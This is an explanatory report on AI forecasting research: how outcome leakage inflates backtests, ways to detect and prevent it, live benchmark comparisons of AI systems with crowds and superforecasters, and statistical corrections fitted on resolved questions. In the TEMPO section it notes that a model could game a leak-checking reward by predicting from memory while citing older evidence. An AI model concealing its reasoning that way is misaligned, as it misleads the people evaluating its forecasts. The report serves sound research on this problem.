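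Comparing earlier and later questions can also suggest leakage where there is none. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' documented cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, with gaps of up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. A model's training data is less out of date a month after its cutoff than a year after, which gives the model a legitimate advantage on earlier questions.

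Zhang and Stadie also proved that backtest scores alone aren't enough to determine the size of a leak. If a model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, it might have scored anything from 0.15 to 1 without leaked information. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't narrow this range.

### How do researchers measure the size of a leak?

Zhang and Stadie narrow the range by adding information from outside the backtest. One method looks for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. The other uses a control model that can't have seen the outcomes. For example, if the tested model's Brier score is 0.05 better on questions from before its cutoff than on questions from after it, and the control's is 0.03 better on the same comparison, the estimated leak is 0.02. Adding 0.02 to the tested model's measured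 Brier score gives a leakage-adjusted score.

They tested both ideas by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. They trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 95 million tokens, or pieces of text. One copy's text included news-style documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the other's included the same documents with the outcomes removed. They randomly varied the number of documents per question from 0 to 64, across 988 questions.

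One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. Questions with no documents showed no effect. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth, so the average understates the leak's effect on the questions that surprised forecasters.

The jump method detected the planted leak but overstated it, estimating 0.052 when the true average was 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were No, so the model became more inclined to answer No to everything. This made its forecasts after the cutoff worse and enlarged the jump. Outcome training can have the same side effect if the training period contains unusually many No answers.

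Four leading commercial models showed no significant jump in error at their own cutoffs, and five models showed no significant leak when compared with a matched control. The exception was GPT-5.5, whose error jumped by 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made in real time. Relative to other companies' models, the jump was only 0.034, which was not significant.

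The tests without a significant result could reliably detect only leaks of at least roughly 0.05 to 0.11. In the mixing example, recalling 20% of the answers improved the model's backtest score by 0.036. The tests would probably miss a leak of that size, even though it would make the mixture worse than the crowd alone.

### Checking the model's stated reasons

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in a forecast's explanation. A program splits the explanation into separate claims and flags any that became public after the forecast date. It then measures each claim's influence by asking for forecasts with different subsets of the claims, and calculates the share of influence that comes from leaked claims.

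The test covered 1,942 Autocast questions that had resolved before every model's cutoff and 827 ForecastBench questions that resolved after it. When the models were told only to respect the date, the leaked share on the old questions was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the new questions, it was between 0.2% and 0.6%, so the method rarely produces false positives.

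These percentages probably understate how often models recall outcomes. A model can remember that an event happened, answer 90%, and justify the answer with facts that were all public by the forecast date. The audit can catch later information in the stated evidence, but it would miss this kind of recall because it doesn't test how the model arrived at the number.

When the models could also search the web with a date filter, the leaked share rose to 4.7–13.1% on old questions and 16.7–18.5% on new ones. The models could not have memorized the outcomes of the new questions, so those leaks must have come mainly from the search results.

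### Leaks through search engines

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date filters fail. They searched Google for pages about 393 resolved Metaculus questions, limiting results to those from before each question opened. A language model then graded the 38,879 pages for information from after that date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. The grader agreed with human reviewers on 76% of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

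Web pages can leak later information in several ways. One database of missile tests first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept updating it through 2023. A 2016 article contained later information only in its sidebar, which mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an outcome. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war, a model asked whether there would be one by 2024 can infer the answer.

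El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaks affect forecasts on 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major clues (lower is better), so almost all the benefit of searching on these questions came from leaks. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose only questions whose answers had leaked.

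Removing leaked pages doesn't eliminate leakage, because the search engine's ranking also reflects later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Each page may be old, but the order of the results still provides a clue to what happened next. A simple keyword search avoids this, though it usually finds less relevant pages.

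### Leaks through the choice of questions

Questions written after the event can also reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues describe a dataset that a language model generated from daily news. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the wording suggests Yes. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right. The creators had added altered questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues still judged more than 90% of the dataset too specific.

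News coverage also determines which questions are left out. If a company shuts down early in 2025, few later articles discuss its revenue, so a question generator is unlikely to produce a question about its third-quarter revenue. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have asked what that revenue would be, and the correct answer would have been zero. A model trained on generated questions may therefore overestimate how often companies survive.

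These biases matter for the outcome-trained models described earlier because several of them learned from generated questions. Testing such a model on questions that people wrote before the event, such as the 293 Metaculus questions used for *Future-as-Label*, helps check whether it has learned more than patterns specific to generated questions.

### What does it cost to use only recent questions?

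The simplest remedy is to use only questions from after the cutoff. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) requires both the forecast date and the resolution date to fall on or after the cutoff. If a model's knowledge runs to June, this rule excludes a question asked in March and resolved in September. The model can't know the result, but it may know three months of news that the March crowd didn't.

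Stated training cutoffs aren't always reliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. This may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months or using the model's release date as the limit.

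The main drawback of using only questions that resolved after all the cutoffs is lost data, since only 48 of Douven's 208 questions qualify. With the Halawi figures, estimating a mixing weight from 48 questions worsens the expected score by about 0.003, which is the entire possible gain. If the model recalls 10% of the answers, using all 208 questions would worsen the score slightly less, by about 0.0024 from recall and imprecision combined. At 20% recall, it would worsen the score by about 0.006, so using only the 48 questions is better. A developer who doesn't know the recall rate can't tell which set to use.

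Using an older model leaves more questions that fall after its training cutoff, but Lee and colleagues note that older models forecast less accurately and lack recent background knowledge.

### Dated archives and filters

An archive of web pages saved before the forecast date prevents later edits from reaching the model. El Lahib and colleagues recommend such archives but did not test them. Lee and colleagues describe one with about 20,000 documents per question on average. Someone has to save the pages in time, and the archive may lack an important page. An archive also doesn't prevent the model from remembering outcomes from its training data.

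Ma and colleagues instead combine live search with a filter. A second model sees the title, address, date and excerpt of each result, but not the forecasting question, and removes anything that appears too recent. An audit found leaks in 1.37% of the remaining results. Each attempt can retrieve up to 20 results, and if leaks were independent, almost a quarter of attempts with 20 results would include at least one. The true share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster in certain questions. They also set the forecast date to the day before resolution, which can itself reveal the answer to a question with a deadline.

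Zhang and colleagues built a stricter system that checks every claim in the model's explanation, searches again if any are too recent, and makes the final forecast only from approved claims. On old questions, this reduced the leaked share for Qwen3.5-35B from 13.1% to 1.8%. Its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161, although leaks must have provided some of the accuracy it lost. For the other two models, the score worsened by only 0.003 to 0.004.

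### Can a model be made ignorant of the future?

Some researchers have trained models entirely on text from before a chosen date. Such a model can't remember later outcomes if its training texts are dated correctly. But each cutoff needs its own model, so monthly cutoffs over ten years would require 120 models. Zhang and Stadie add that a model old enough to predate the outcome of every test question is too outdated to stand in for a current one. Researchers can use it to show that a training method works, but not to show how well a commercial model would have forecast.

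In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried to train existing models to use only evidence available by the forecast date. The model has to list its evidence with dates before answering. It writes a group of answers for each task, and a checker looks for claims that use evidence from after the forecast date. If any answer in the group contains such a claim, the reward depends only on having fewer of them. Otherwise, the reward depends mainly on accuracy.

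They trained two Qwen models on about 900 to 1,200 examples for each of three tasks: ranking stocks, predicting athletes' salaries and predicting court decisions. The share of leaked claims fell from 2.1–12.7% to 0.6–3.7%. Accuracy improved in five of the six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, stock ranking with the newer model, it fell from 0.690 to 0.630 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The training questions come from before the models' cutoffs, so a model may remember the answers. It can then earn the full accuracy reward by predicting from memory and citing older facts that support the prediction. Training could thus hide recall instead of removing it. Testing the trained models on questions from after the cutoff would help show whether this happens, but Zhang and Stadie used those questions only to test the untrained versions. They also did not test the method on questions with crowd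 forecasts.

### Poorly remembered and invented events

Lee and colleagues suggest training on past events that models have memorized poorly. Comparisons are a good source, because a model may have learned two facts without learning how they compare. Lee and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who tested whether models could pick which of two research ideas had performed better on a benchmark. Systems not trained on this task did no better than chance. After training on 7,000 pairs, a model picked correctly in 77% of 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff.

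That is good evidence that a model can learn a skill from old data and apply it to new questions of the same type. Lee and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the skill helps with general forecasting. Comparisons of this kind also rarely come with a crowd forecast, so a model can't learn from them where crowds are wrong.

They also propose inventing alternative histories. A developer takes a real event, such as the successful Starship flight of March 2024, and picks an earlier date when the result was still uncertain. A language model then writes fictional news from that date onward, leading to a failed flight. Because memory is now sometimes wrong, the model in training has to read the articles instead of relying on it. Neeman and colleagues (2023) found that similar training on altered documents made question-answering models rely more on the text they were given.

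But invented outcomes can't show how often things really happen. If half of the examples are reversed, the event happens in 50% of them, whatever its true frequency. Lee and colleagues propose using a model's own earlier probabilities to choose the examples, which would distort the frequencies less. But if a model gives 60% to events that happen 80% of the time, the invented data will tend to preserve that error. The fictional articles may also hint at the outcome because their writer already knew it. The method could teach a model to use evidence, but correcting its probabilities would still require real outcomes.

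### Is a crowd forecast a safer label for old questions?

A crowd forecast recorded before the outcome is a safer training label than the outcome itself in one respect, because training on it discourages the model from answering with a remembered result. If the crowd gave 60% and the event happened, a model that remembers the result and answers 100% gets a squared-error penalty of 0.16. With the outcome as the label, the same answer would get no penalty.

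A model trained to match crowd forecasts can still benefit a little from remembering outcomes, because events that happened usually had higher crowd forecasts. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 80% to half of the questions and 40% to the rest, and the model can't tell the two halves apart from the news. The average crowd forecast was 67% for events that happened and 50% for those that didn't. A model that remembers the outcomes does best by answering 67% and 50%, a gap of 17 points, whereas if it were trained on outcomes it would learn to answer 100% and 0%. The gap shrinks as the model gets better at inferring the crowd forecast from the news. The model may also remember the crowd forecast itself, which would also reduce its need to read the news.

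A model trained on old crowd forecasts inherits the crowd's systematic errors. Platt scaling on old outcomes can safely remove some of these errors. It uses only the crowd's forecast and the outcome, so a language model's memory can't affect the fit. A developer could recalibrate the old crowd forecasts this way, train the model on the corrected forecasts, and save the outcomes from after the cutoff for fitting the mixing weight. This assumes that the crowd still makes the same errors, and it corrects only those that depend on the crowd's forecast or on a simple category such as the topic. Finding errors that depend on the details of a question still requires outcomes that the model doesn't remember.

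## Have systems that see the crowd forecast beaten it in live tests?

Live tests have not yet clearly shown that any AI system beats a crowd forecast it can see, although one system, from the company Cassi AI, may do so. Several systems now forecast about as well as expert humans, which is a different achievement from beating a crowd. In a live test, the system makes its forecast while the question is still open, and the organisers score it after the question resolves. This is the surest way to keep the outcome from the system, because no training text, search result or edited web page can contain the answer, and nobody can choose the forecast date with hindsight.

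### What would copying the price score?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test that issues 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are about published statistics, and the other half come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One of these "market questions" is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The benchmark accepts forecasts only about events that have not happened yet (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025).

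Models on ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard get no crowd forecast and no tools. Entrants on its tournament leaderboard may use any tools, and they get the current price or crowd forecast for each market question. The human comparison group also saw these prices. They were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and they answered one round of questions in July 2024.

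The supplied price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, but the scoring uses the price on the due date. Let *a* be a forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and let C be the market's average score over all questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. The published score is

100 × (1 − √(C + a)),

so perfect forecasts would score 100 on questions of average difficulty and answering 50% every time would score 50. Someone who submitted the due-date price would have an *a* of zero and score 72.3. The older price is less accurate by 0.0076, so copying it would score 70.9. These calculations come from Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, which gives the following scores for market questions on that date:

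| Forecast | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| The Institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy of the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 |

Seeing the supplied price improved the baseline models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored better on average by submitting it unchanged. Three quarters of the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard scored no better than copying the supplied price would have.

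Some models do little except copy the market prices they are given. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 ranked first among language models on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the supplied prices. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

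### Did anyone beat the price?

Dominus compared 527 entries with the market, each on at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, the analysis drew 2,000 random samples from the entry's questions and recalculated the entry's average lead or deficit against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

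Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price entrants were shown, but the test uses the newer due-date price. An entrant who copied the price they were shown would be 0.0076 behind on average, and with enough questions that gap alone would count as significantly worse. The due-date price is still the right one for judging whether an entrant beat the crowd, because entrants could use news up to the due date.

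Two forecasters beat the market before the correction. Cassi's entry of 10 May 2026 had a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecaster median was 0.017 better (0.002 to 0.035). Their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017, respectively. A p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large if the forecaster were no better than the market.

The correction is necessary because a few entries among hundreds will look good by luck. Dominus estimates that about 90 of the 527 entries were close enough to the market that their true lead could be zero. If it were zero for all 90, about two of them (2.5%) would still appear to beat the market significantly, which is the same number that did.

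The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Dominus used, aims to keep flukes to 5% of the entries that it singles out. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the longest list whose last p-value is at most

0.05 × k/527,

where k is the length of the list. For a list of one, the limit is about 0.0001, so Cassi's 0.004 is some 40 times too large. A p-value of 0.004 would pass if at least 43 entries had done that well, because luck would rarely produce so many. Only Cassi did.

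If someone picks a forecaster before seeing any results, there is only one test, and its p-value needs no correction. Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for both forecasters because other people had already named them in public. The argument works for the superforecasters, whom the Institute chose for their earlier records. It is weaker for Cassi, which the Institute named in July because it was leading on market questions. The August test scored the same system's forecasts again, with a few more weeks of outcomes. The leader of a large field has usually been lucky as well as good, and the August scores would still include any luck from July. A cleaner test would use only questions that Cassi's system forecast after July.

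A different weakness of the superforecasters' result is that it depends on 57 questions, all answered on a single day. They scored 0.083 on those questions, and the market scored 0.100. Dominus's sampling also treats questions as unrelated, so the intervals for both forecasters are too narrow if one event decided several questions.

Any lead over the market probably comes from a minority of questions. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room to improve on the market. The average entrant did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and Halawi and colleagues had found a similar pattern for their system.

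### Have AI systems matched the superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters instead of with the market. On the overall score, which weights market and statistical questions equally, it found no statistically significant difference between the superforecaster median and the entries from Cassi (p = 0.41) or from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

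A high p-value can mean either that two forecasters are equally good or that there are too few data to tell them apart. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

The superforecasters and the newer AI systems haven't forecast any of the same questions. On market questions, the comparison therefore depends on how far each beat or trailed the market price on different questions, up to two years apart. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from an easier mix of questions and found that adjusting for it changed their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. That check can't show whether markets have become easier or harder to beat since 2024. The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, in which both groups could forecast the same questions.

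Scores from different dates are not comparable either. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, but their published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because newly resolved questions were harder for the market and raised C by 37%. The same C applies to every entrant, so this doesn't explain why Cassi overtook them.

### How does Cassi use the crowd forecast?

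Cassi has published only an outline of its method. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) describes how the system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news and discards old or irrelevant results. Several language models then make forecasts. The version described in January used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Another model reads their reasoning and produces a single probability.

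For market questions, the system then compares this probability with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. An entry with this step scored nearly 0.01 better than Cassi's entry without it. Cassi doesn't recalibrate the final forecasts, because it found that current models are already broadly well calibrated. By July the company had improved how the system gathers and combines information but kept the overall design.

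The system makes its own forecast before it considers the price, as in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment. It keeps small disagreements with the market and reviews only large ones. The published outline doesn't say how large a difference triggers the review or what instructions the reviewing model receives, so other developers can't reproduce it exactly. The outline also mentions no training on crowd forecasts or outcomes, so Cassi's results are evidence about using a crowd forecast when forecasting, not about learning from one.

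### Murphy's backtest

The strongest result against a crowd baseline comes from a backtest. Murphy built a system that works through a question in up to ten steps. At each step, a language model updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence on both sides, then decides what to look up next. The system runs this process five times independently and averages the resulting probabilities in log odds. On market questions, it sees the market price from the start.

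Murphy tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, half of them market questions. The scores below use ForecastBench's formula without its adjustment for difficulty. The last column converts them to Brier scores.

| Forecast on market questions | Score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy's system, with the crowd forecast | 85.2 | 0.022 |
| Cassi's entry at the time | 82.0 | 0.032 |
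| Crowd forecast alone | 81.5 | 0.034 |
| Murphy's system, without the crowd forecast | 77.1 | 0.052 |

The lead over the crowd was statistically significant (p < 0.001). None of the four entries from other developers differed significantly from the crowd, but those entries had forecast live, while Murphy ran the new system months later.

The questions came from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the main risk is leakage through searches. Murphy filtered the search results in several ways, and an audit estimated the remaining leakage at 1.5%. But the system's Brier score was about 0.012 better than the crowd's, or about 2.5 in total over 200 questions. If the crowd gives 90% to something that doesn't happen, its Brier score on that question is 0.81, so leaked answers to three such questions would be enough to produce the whole lead.

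If the crowd baseline is the price that ForecastBench supplies, Murphy's system also had up to ten more days of news than that price reflected. In Dominus's larger sample, prices became 0.0076 more accurate over those ten days, which is more than half of the system's lead.

Another reason to doubt the result is that in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a similar system's lead on 200 market questions could have been due to chance. Testing the system live would avoid most of these doubts. The backtest does clearly show that the system relied heavily on the crowd forecast, since without it the system did considerably worse than the crowd.

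### How much do models add to the price?

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, measured how much information forecasts add to the market price on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It fit one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that also uses the forecast, then took the difference between their log scores as the information the forecast adds. It corrected for the small improvement in fit that comes from adding any variable, even a useless one.

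Leading language models added about 0.001 to the log score, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 on the one round they answered. If the price gave a 70% chance to the outcome that happened, a gain of 0.09 is like raising that chance to almost 77%, and a gain of 0.001 is like raising it to 70.07%.

These models were mostly the benchmark's own runs with simple prompts, so the result is weak evidence about systems that do extensive research. Such systems appeared to add somewhat more, but Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, considers that evidence fragile. The estimate is also less favorable than the results from mixtures fitted on past questions, in which models without news improved on a recalibrated starting forecast by about 3%.

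Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will follow the market when it moves. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures traders swung towards the view that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison. The criticism fits GPT-4.5, but it can't be true of every system that sees a price. If Cassi's lead over the market is real, its system's forecasts must differ from the price in the right direction more than in the wrong one.

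### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a regular tournament for AI forecasting systems, or bots, in which a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. In the summer 2026 season, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The score for each question is

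100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A result of −0.26 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 0.3% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2025, the result was −20, or 18% less.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
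| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about three points, so the bots could be anywhere from about six points behind the professionals to six points ahead. But the improvement since 2025 is much too large to be luck.

The bots in this tournament did not see the professionals' forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), the bots had an hour and a half to answer each question. The professionals had three days and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which gave them a small crowd to consult. Some questions also appeared on the main Metaculus site, however, and bots that search the web may have found a crowd forecast or a market there.

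Metaculus chose the ten best bots fairly, using only questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot could not join the team through luck on the questions that counted. Team size also mattered. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12. Individual professionals still have an edge, with four of the ten finishing ahead of every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

### The Metaculus Cup

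The Metaculus Cup is mainly a contest for people. Bots may enter but don't receive prizes (Metaculus, 2026). AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won the Cup. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a few weeks before the end, the bot laertes was already first, people were second and third, and Cassi's bot was fourth. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring Cup.

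The specialised systems did better than much simpler bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's own bots, which give a language model some news and a standard prompt, placed between 23rd and 37th in three Cups from summer 2025 to spring 2026.

Winning the Cup doesn't show that a system can beat the professionals' team without help, because both people and bots can use the crowd forecast on a question once Metaculus reveals it. The winners also finished ahead of individual entrants, and the crowd forecast is normally better than almost all individual entrants. Metaculus says its crowd forecast has ranked among the site's top ten in every two-year period since 2016. With hundreds of entrants, winning one season also takes some luck, so it is weaker evidence than the sharp narrowing of the gap to the professionals between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

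There is less evidence on whether systems can beat a crowd without seeing its forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes Metaculus data from May 2026 in which AI models were approaching the site's crowd forecast but still well behind the professionals. By November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. Both let entrants see a crowd forecast, so neither can show whether a system could beat the crowd without that help.

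## Does a correction learned on resolved questions hold for those that resolve late or never?

Developers can fit corrections only to questions that have resolved, and live tests can score only those questions. Recalibration curves, mixing weights and training on outcomes therefore all rely on the crowd making similar errors on resolved and unresolved questions. If the errors differ, a correction can make forecasts on unresolved questions worse, and no test on resolved questions will reveal it.

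### How do resolved questions differ?

Resolved questions tend to have short horizons. They also tend to have clearer criteria, because vague questions are more likely to end without an answer. Unless the developer waits for every deadline, the resolved questions will also include too many Yes answers, as in the 70-day example.

Le used only contracts with a definite answer. Among Kalshi markets past their closing date, 98.6% had one. The share was lowest in politics, at 94.1%, where prices were also least well calibrated. Of the political markets that resolved, 40.2% resolved Yes. Counting the unanswered ones as all No or all Yes would put the Yes share among all political markets at 37.8% or 43.7%, so missing answers can shift it by only a few points. Long questions are a bigger gap, because the Kalshi trades run only from July 2021 to the end of 2025, and a question that stays open for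 five years can't be among the resolved ones.

### Joining many crowd forecasts to a few outcomes

Statisticians have a formal method for combining many cheap labels with a few true ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the true labels to estimate the average error of the cheap ones, then subtract that error from the cheap labels' average. Applied to forecasting, the corrected average is

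average crowd forecast on open questions − (average crowd forecast on resolved questions − share that resolved Yes).

Suppose the crowd's forecasts average 30% on 1,000 open questions. On 100 resolved questions, its forecasts averaged 32%, and 27% of those questions resolved yes, so the forecasts were five points too high on average. Subtracting five points from the open questions' average gives a corrected average of 25%.

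The standard error of this estimate is

√(v/n + u/N),

where v is the variance of the crowd's error on the n resolved questions and u is the variance of the crowd's forecasts on the N open ones. If the crowd's Brier score was 0.15, then v is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and v/n gives a standard error of 0.038. The second term adds less than 0.001 if the crowd's forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 17% to 33%. It includes the crowd's original 30%, so 100 outcomes are too few to show that the crowd is biased at all.

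The crowd forecasts do make the estimate more precise. The estimate from outcomes alone has a standard error of 0.044, and it would need about 28 more outcomes to match the precision of the combined estimate. In other fields, predictions can reduce the amount of data needed by much more. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human-labelled images with a classifier's help, and 449 without it, to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. In forecasting, v stays large because even a perfect forecaster can't predict chance, whereas a good classifier can be right about almost every image.

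*PPI++* (2023) gives the predicted labels a weight λ, chosen from the data. In the example, the estimate becomes 0.27 + λ(0.30 − 0.32), which is 25% when λ is 1 and 27% when λ is 0. Choosing λ this way protects the estimate from uninformative crowd forecasts. But a lower λ makes the estimate rely more on open questions coming true as often as resolved ones.

### Why doesn't this correct each question?

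The method estimates only the average error. Suppose the crowd is 15 points too high on half of the open questions and 5 points too low on the other half. The average error is five points, as before, but subtracting five from every forecast leaves the first half 10 points too high and the second half 10 points too low. The expected Brier score improves by only 0.0025, and uncertainty in the correction cancels about 0.0015 of that. Subtracting five points would also turn a forecast of 3% into a negative probability.

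Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that could train a model to give different answers to different questions. Its loss has three parts: the model's loss against the crowd's forecasts on unresolved questions, plus its loss against the outcomes on resolved questions, minus its loss against the crowd's forecasts on the resolved questions. With squared error, a model that gives one answer to every question in the example learns to predict 25%. The crowd's error cancels on average under this loss, whereas a penalty for departing from the crowd's forecasts keeps a fixed share of that error however much data there is.

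This objective could be risky for a language model that can memorise its training questions. If the crowd gave m and the outcome was y, a resolved question contributes

(q − y)² − (q − m)² = (m − y)(2q − y − m)

to the loss when the model answers q. This is a straight line in q, so on a question that resolved Yes, the pull towards 100% is as strong at 99% as at 60%. Under ordinary squared error, the pull fades as the forecast approaches the outcome. It may be safer to estimate a simple correction first and then train the model on the corrected crowd forecasts.

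### What if the resolved questions aren't a random sample?

The basic method assumes that resolved and open questions come from the same population. Correcting just the average requires only that the crowd's average error be the same in both groups. Early Yes answers can violate even this weaker condition. Suppose 10 of the 27 Yes answers in the example came from long questions that resolved before their deadlines, while similar questions are still open. Without those 10, 17 of the remaining 90 questions resolved Yes, or 19%. If the crowd's forecasts on those 90 also averaged 32%, they were 13 points too high instead of five, and the corrected average is 17% instead of 25%. This eight-point difference is about twice the standard error, which doesn't account for it because the formula covers only random variation.

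If the resolved and open questions differ in known ways, a developer can reweight the resolved ones to match the open ones. Suppose 80 of the 100 resolved questions were short and 20 were long, and the crowd was 2 points too high on the short ones and 17 on the long ones, for an average error of 5 points. If 80% of the open questions are long, the average error there is 14 points, and the corrected average is 16%. The standard error rises from 4 points to about 7, because most of the correction now depends on the 20 long questions.

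Reweighting requires that questions with the same recorded features be equally likely to come true whether or not they have resolved. It also requires some resolved questions of every kind, a condition known as positivity or overlap. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that several extensions of prediction-powered inference depend on this condition. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes estimators for groups with different features, because existing estimators offered no general solution.

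No amount of data from one kind of question can replace data from another. In *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026), the task was to measure a clothing classifier's errors on images rotated by 20 degrees. Labels for unrotated images alone could not achieve the required precision, however many there were, but combining them with labels for rotated images could, given an assumed limit on how much the two kinds differed. By the same reasoning, a million resolved one-month questions can't establish how wrong the crowd is about the next ten years.

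### Does the crowd's error change with the horizon?

Market prices seem to become less reliable further from the event. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found that prices were reasonably well calibrated close to expiry but had a significant favourite–longshot bias for distant events. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026), the data covered more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former prediction market, and the bias was 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

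One explanation is that long bets tie up money. A trader who thinks a 50-cent share is worth 60 cents expects to make 10 cents whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, a bond paying 4% would earn slightly more on the same 50 cents, with much less risk. The resulting lack of trade pushes prices towards 50% because the return on correcting a mispricing depends on its direction. At a price of 20 cents, a Yes share costs 20 cents and a No share costs 80, so a two-cent mispricing offers a return of 10% to Yes buyers but only 2.5% to No buyers. Traders therefore have more reason to correct a low price when it is too low than when it is too high.

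Le's corrections for Kalshi prices follow the same pattern. Averaged over topics and trade sizes, the recalibration slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 with more than a month left. A slope of 1.32 would raise a price of 70% to 75%. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* describes fitting a single curve to all trades as the usual approach. That curve would therefore correct long-dated prices too little.

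Such a correction can be hard to apply to an open question because Le's slopes depend on the time until a contract closes. If a contract closes early when its event happens, its last trades count as short-horizon trades, even if the deadline was a year away. A developer with an open question knows the deadline but not when the event will happen, and so can't tell which slope applies. Fitting the correction by time to the deadline would avoid this.

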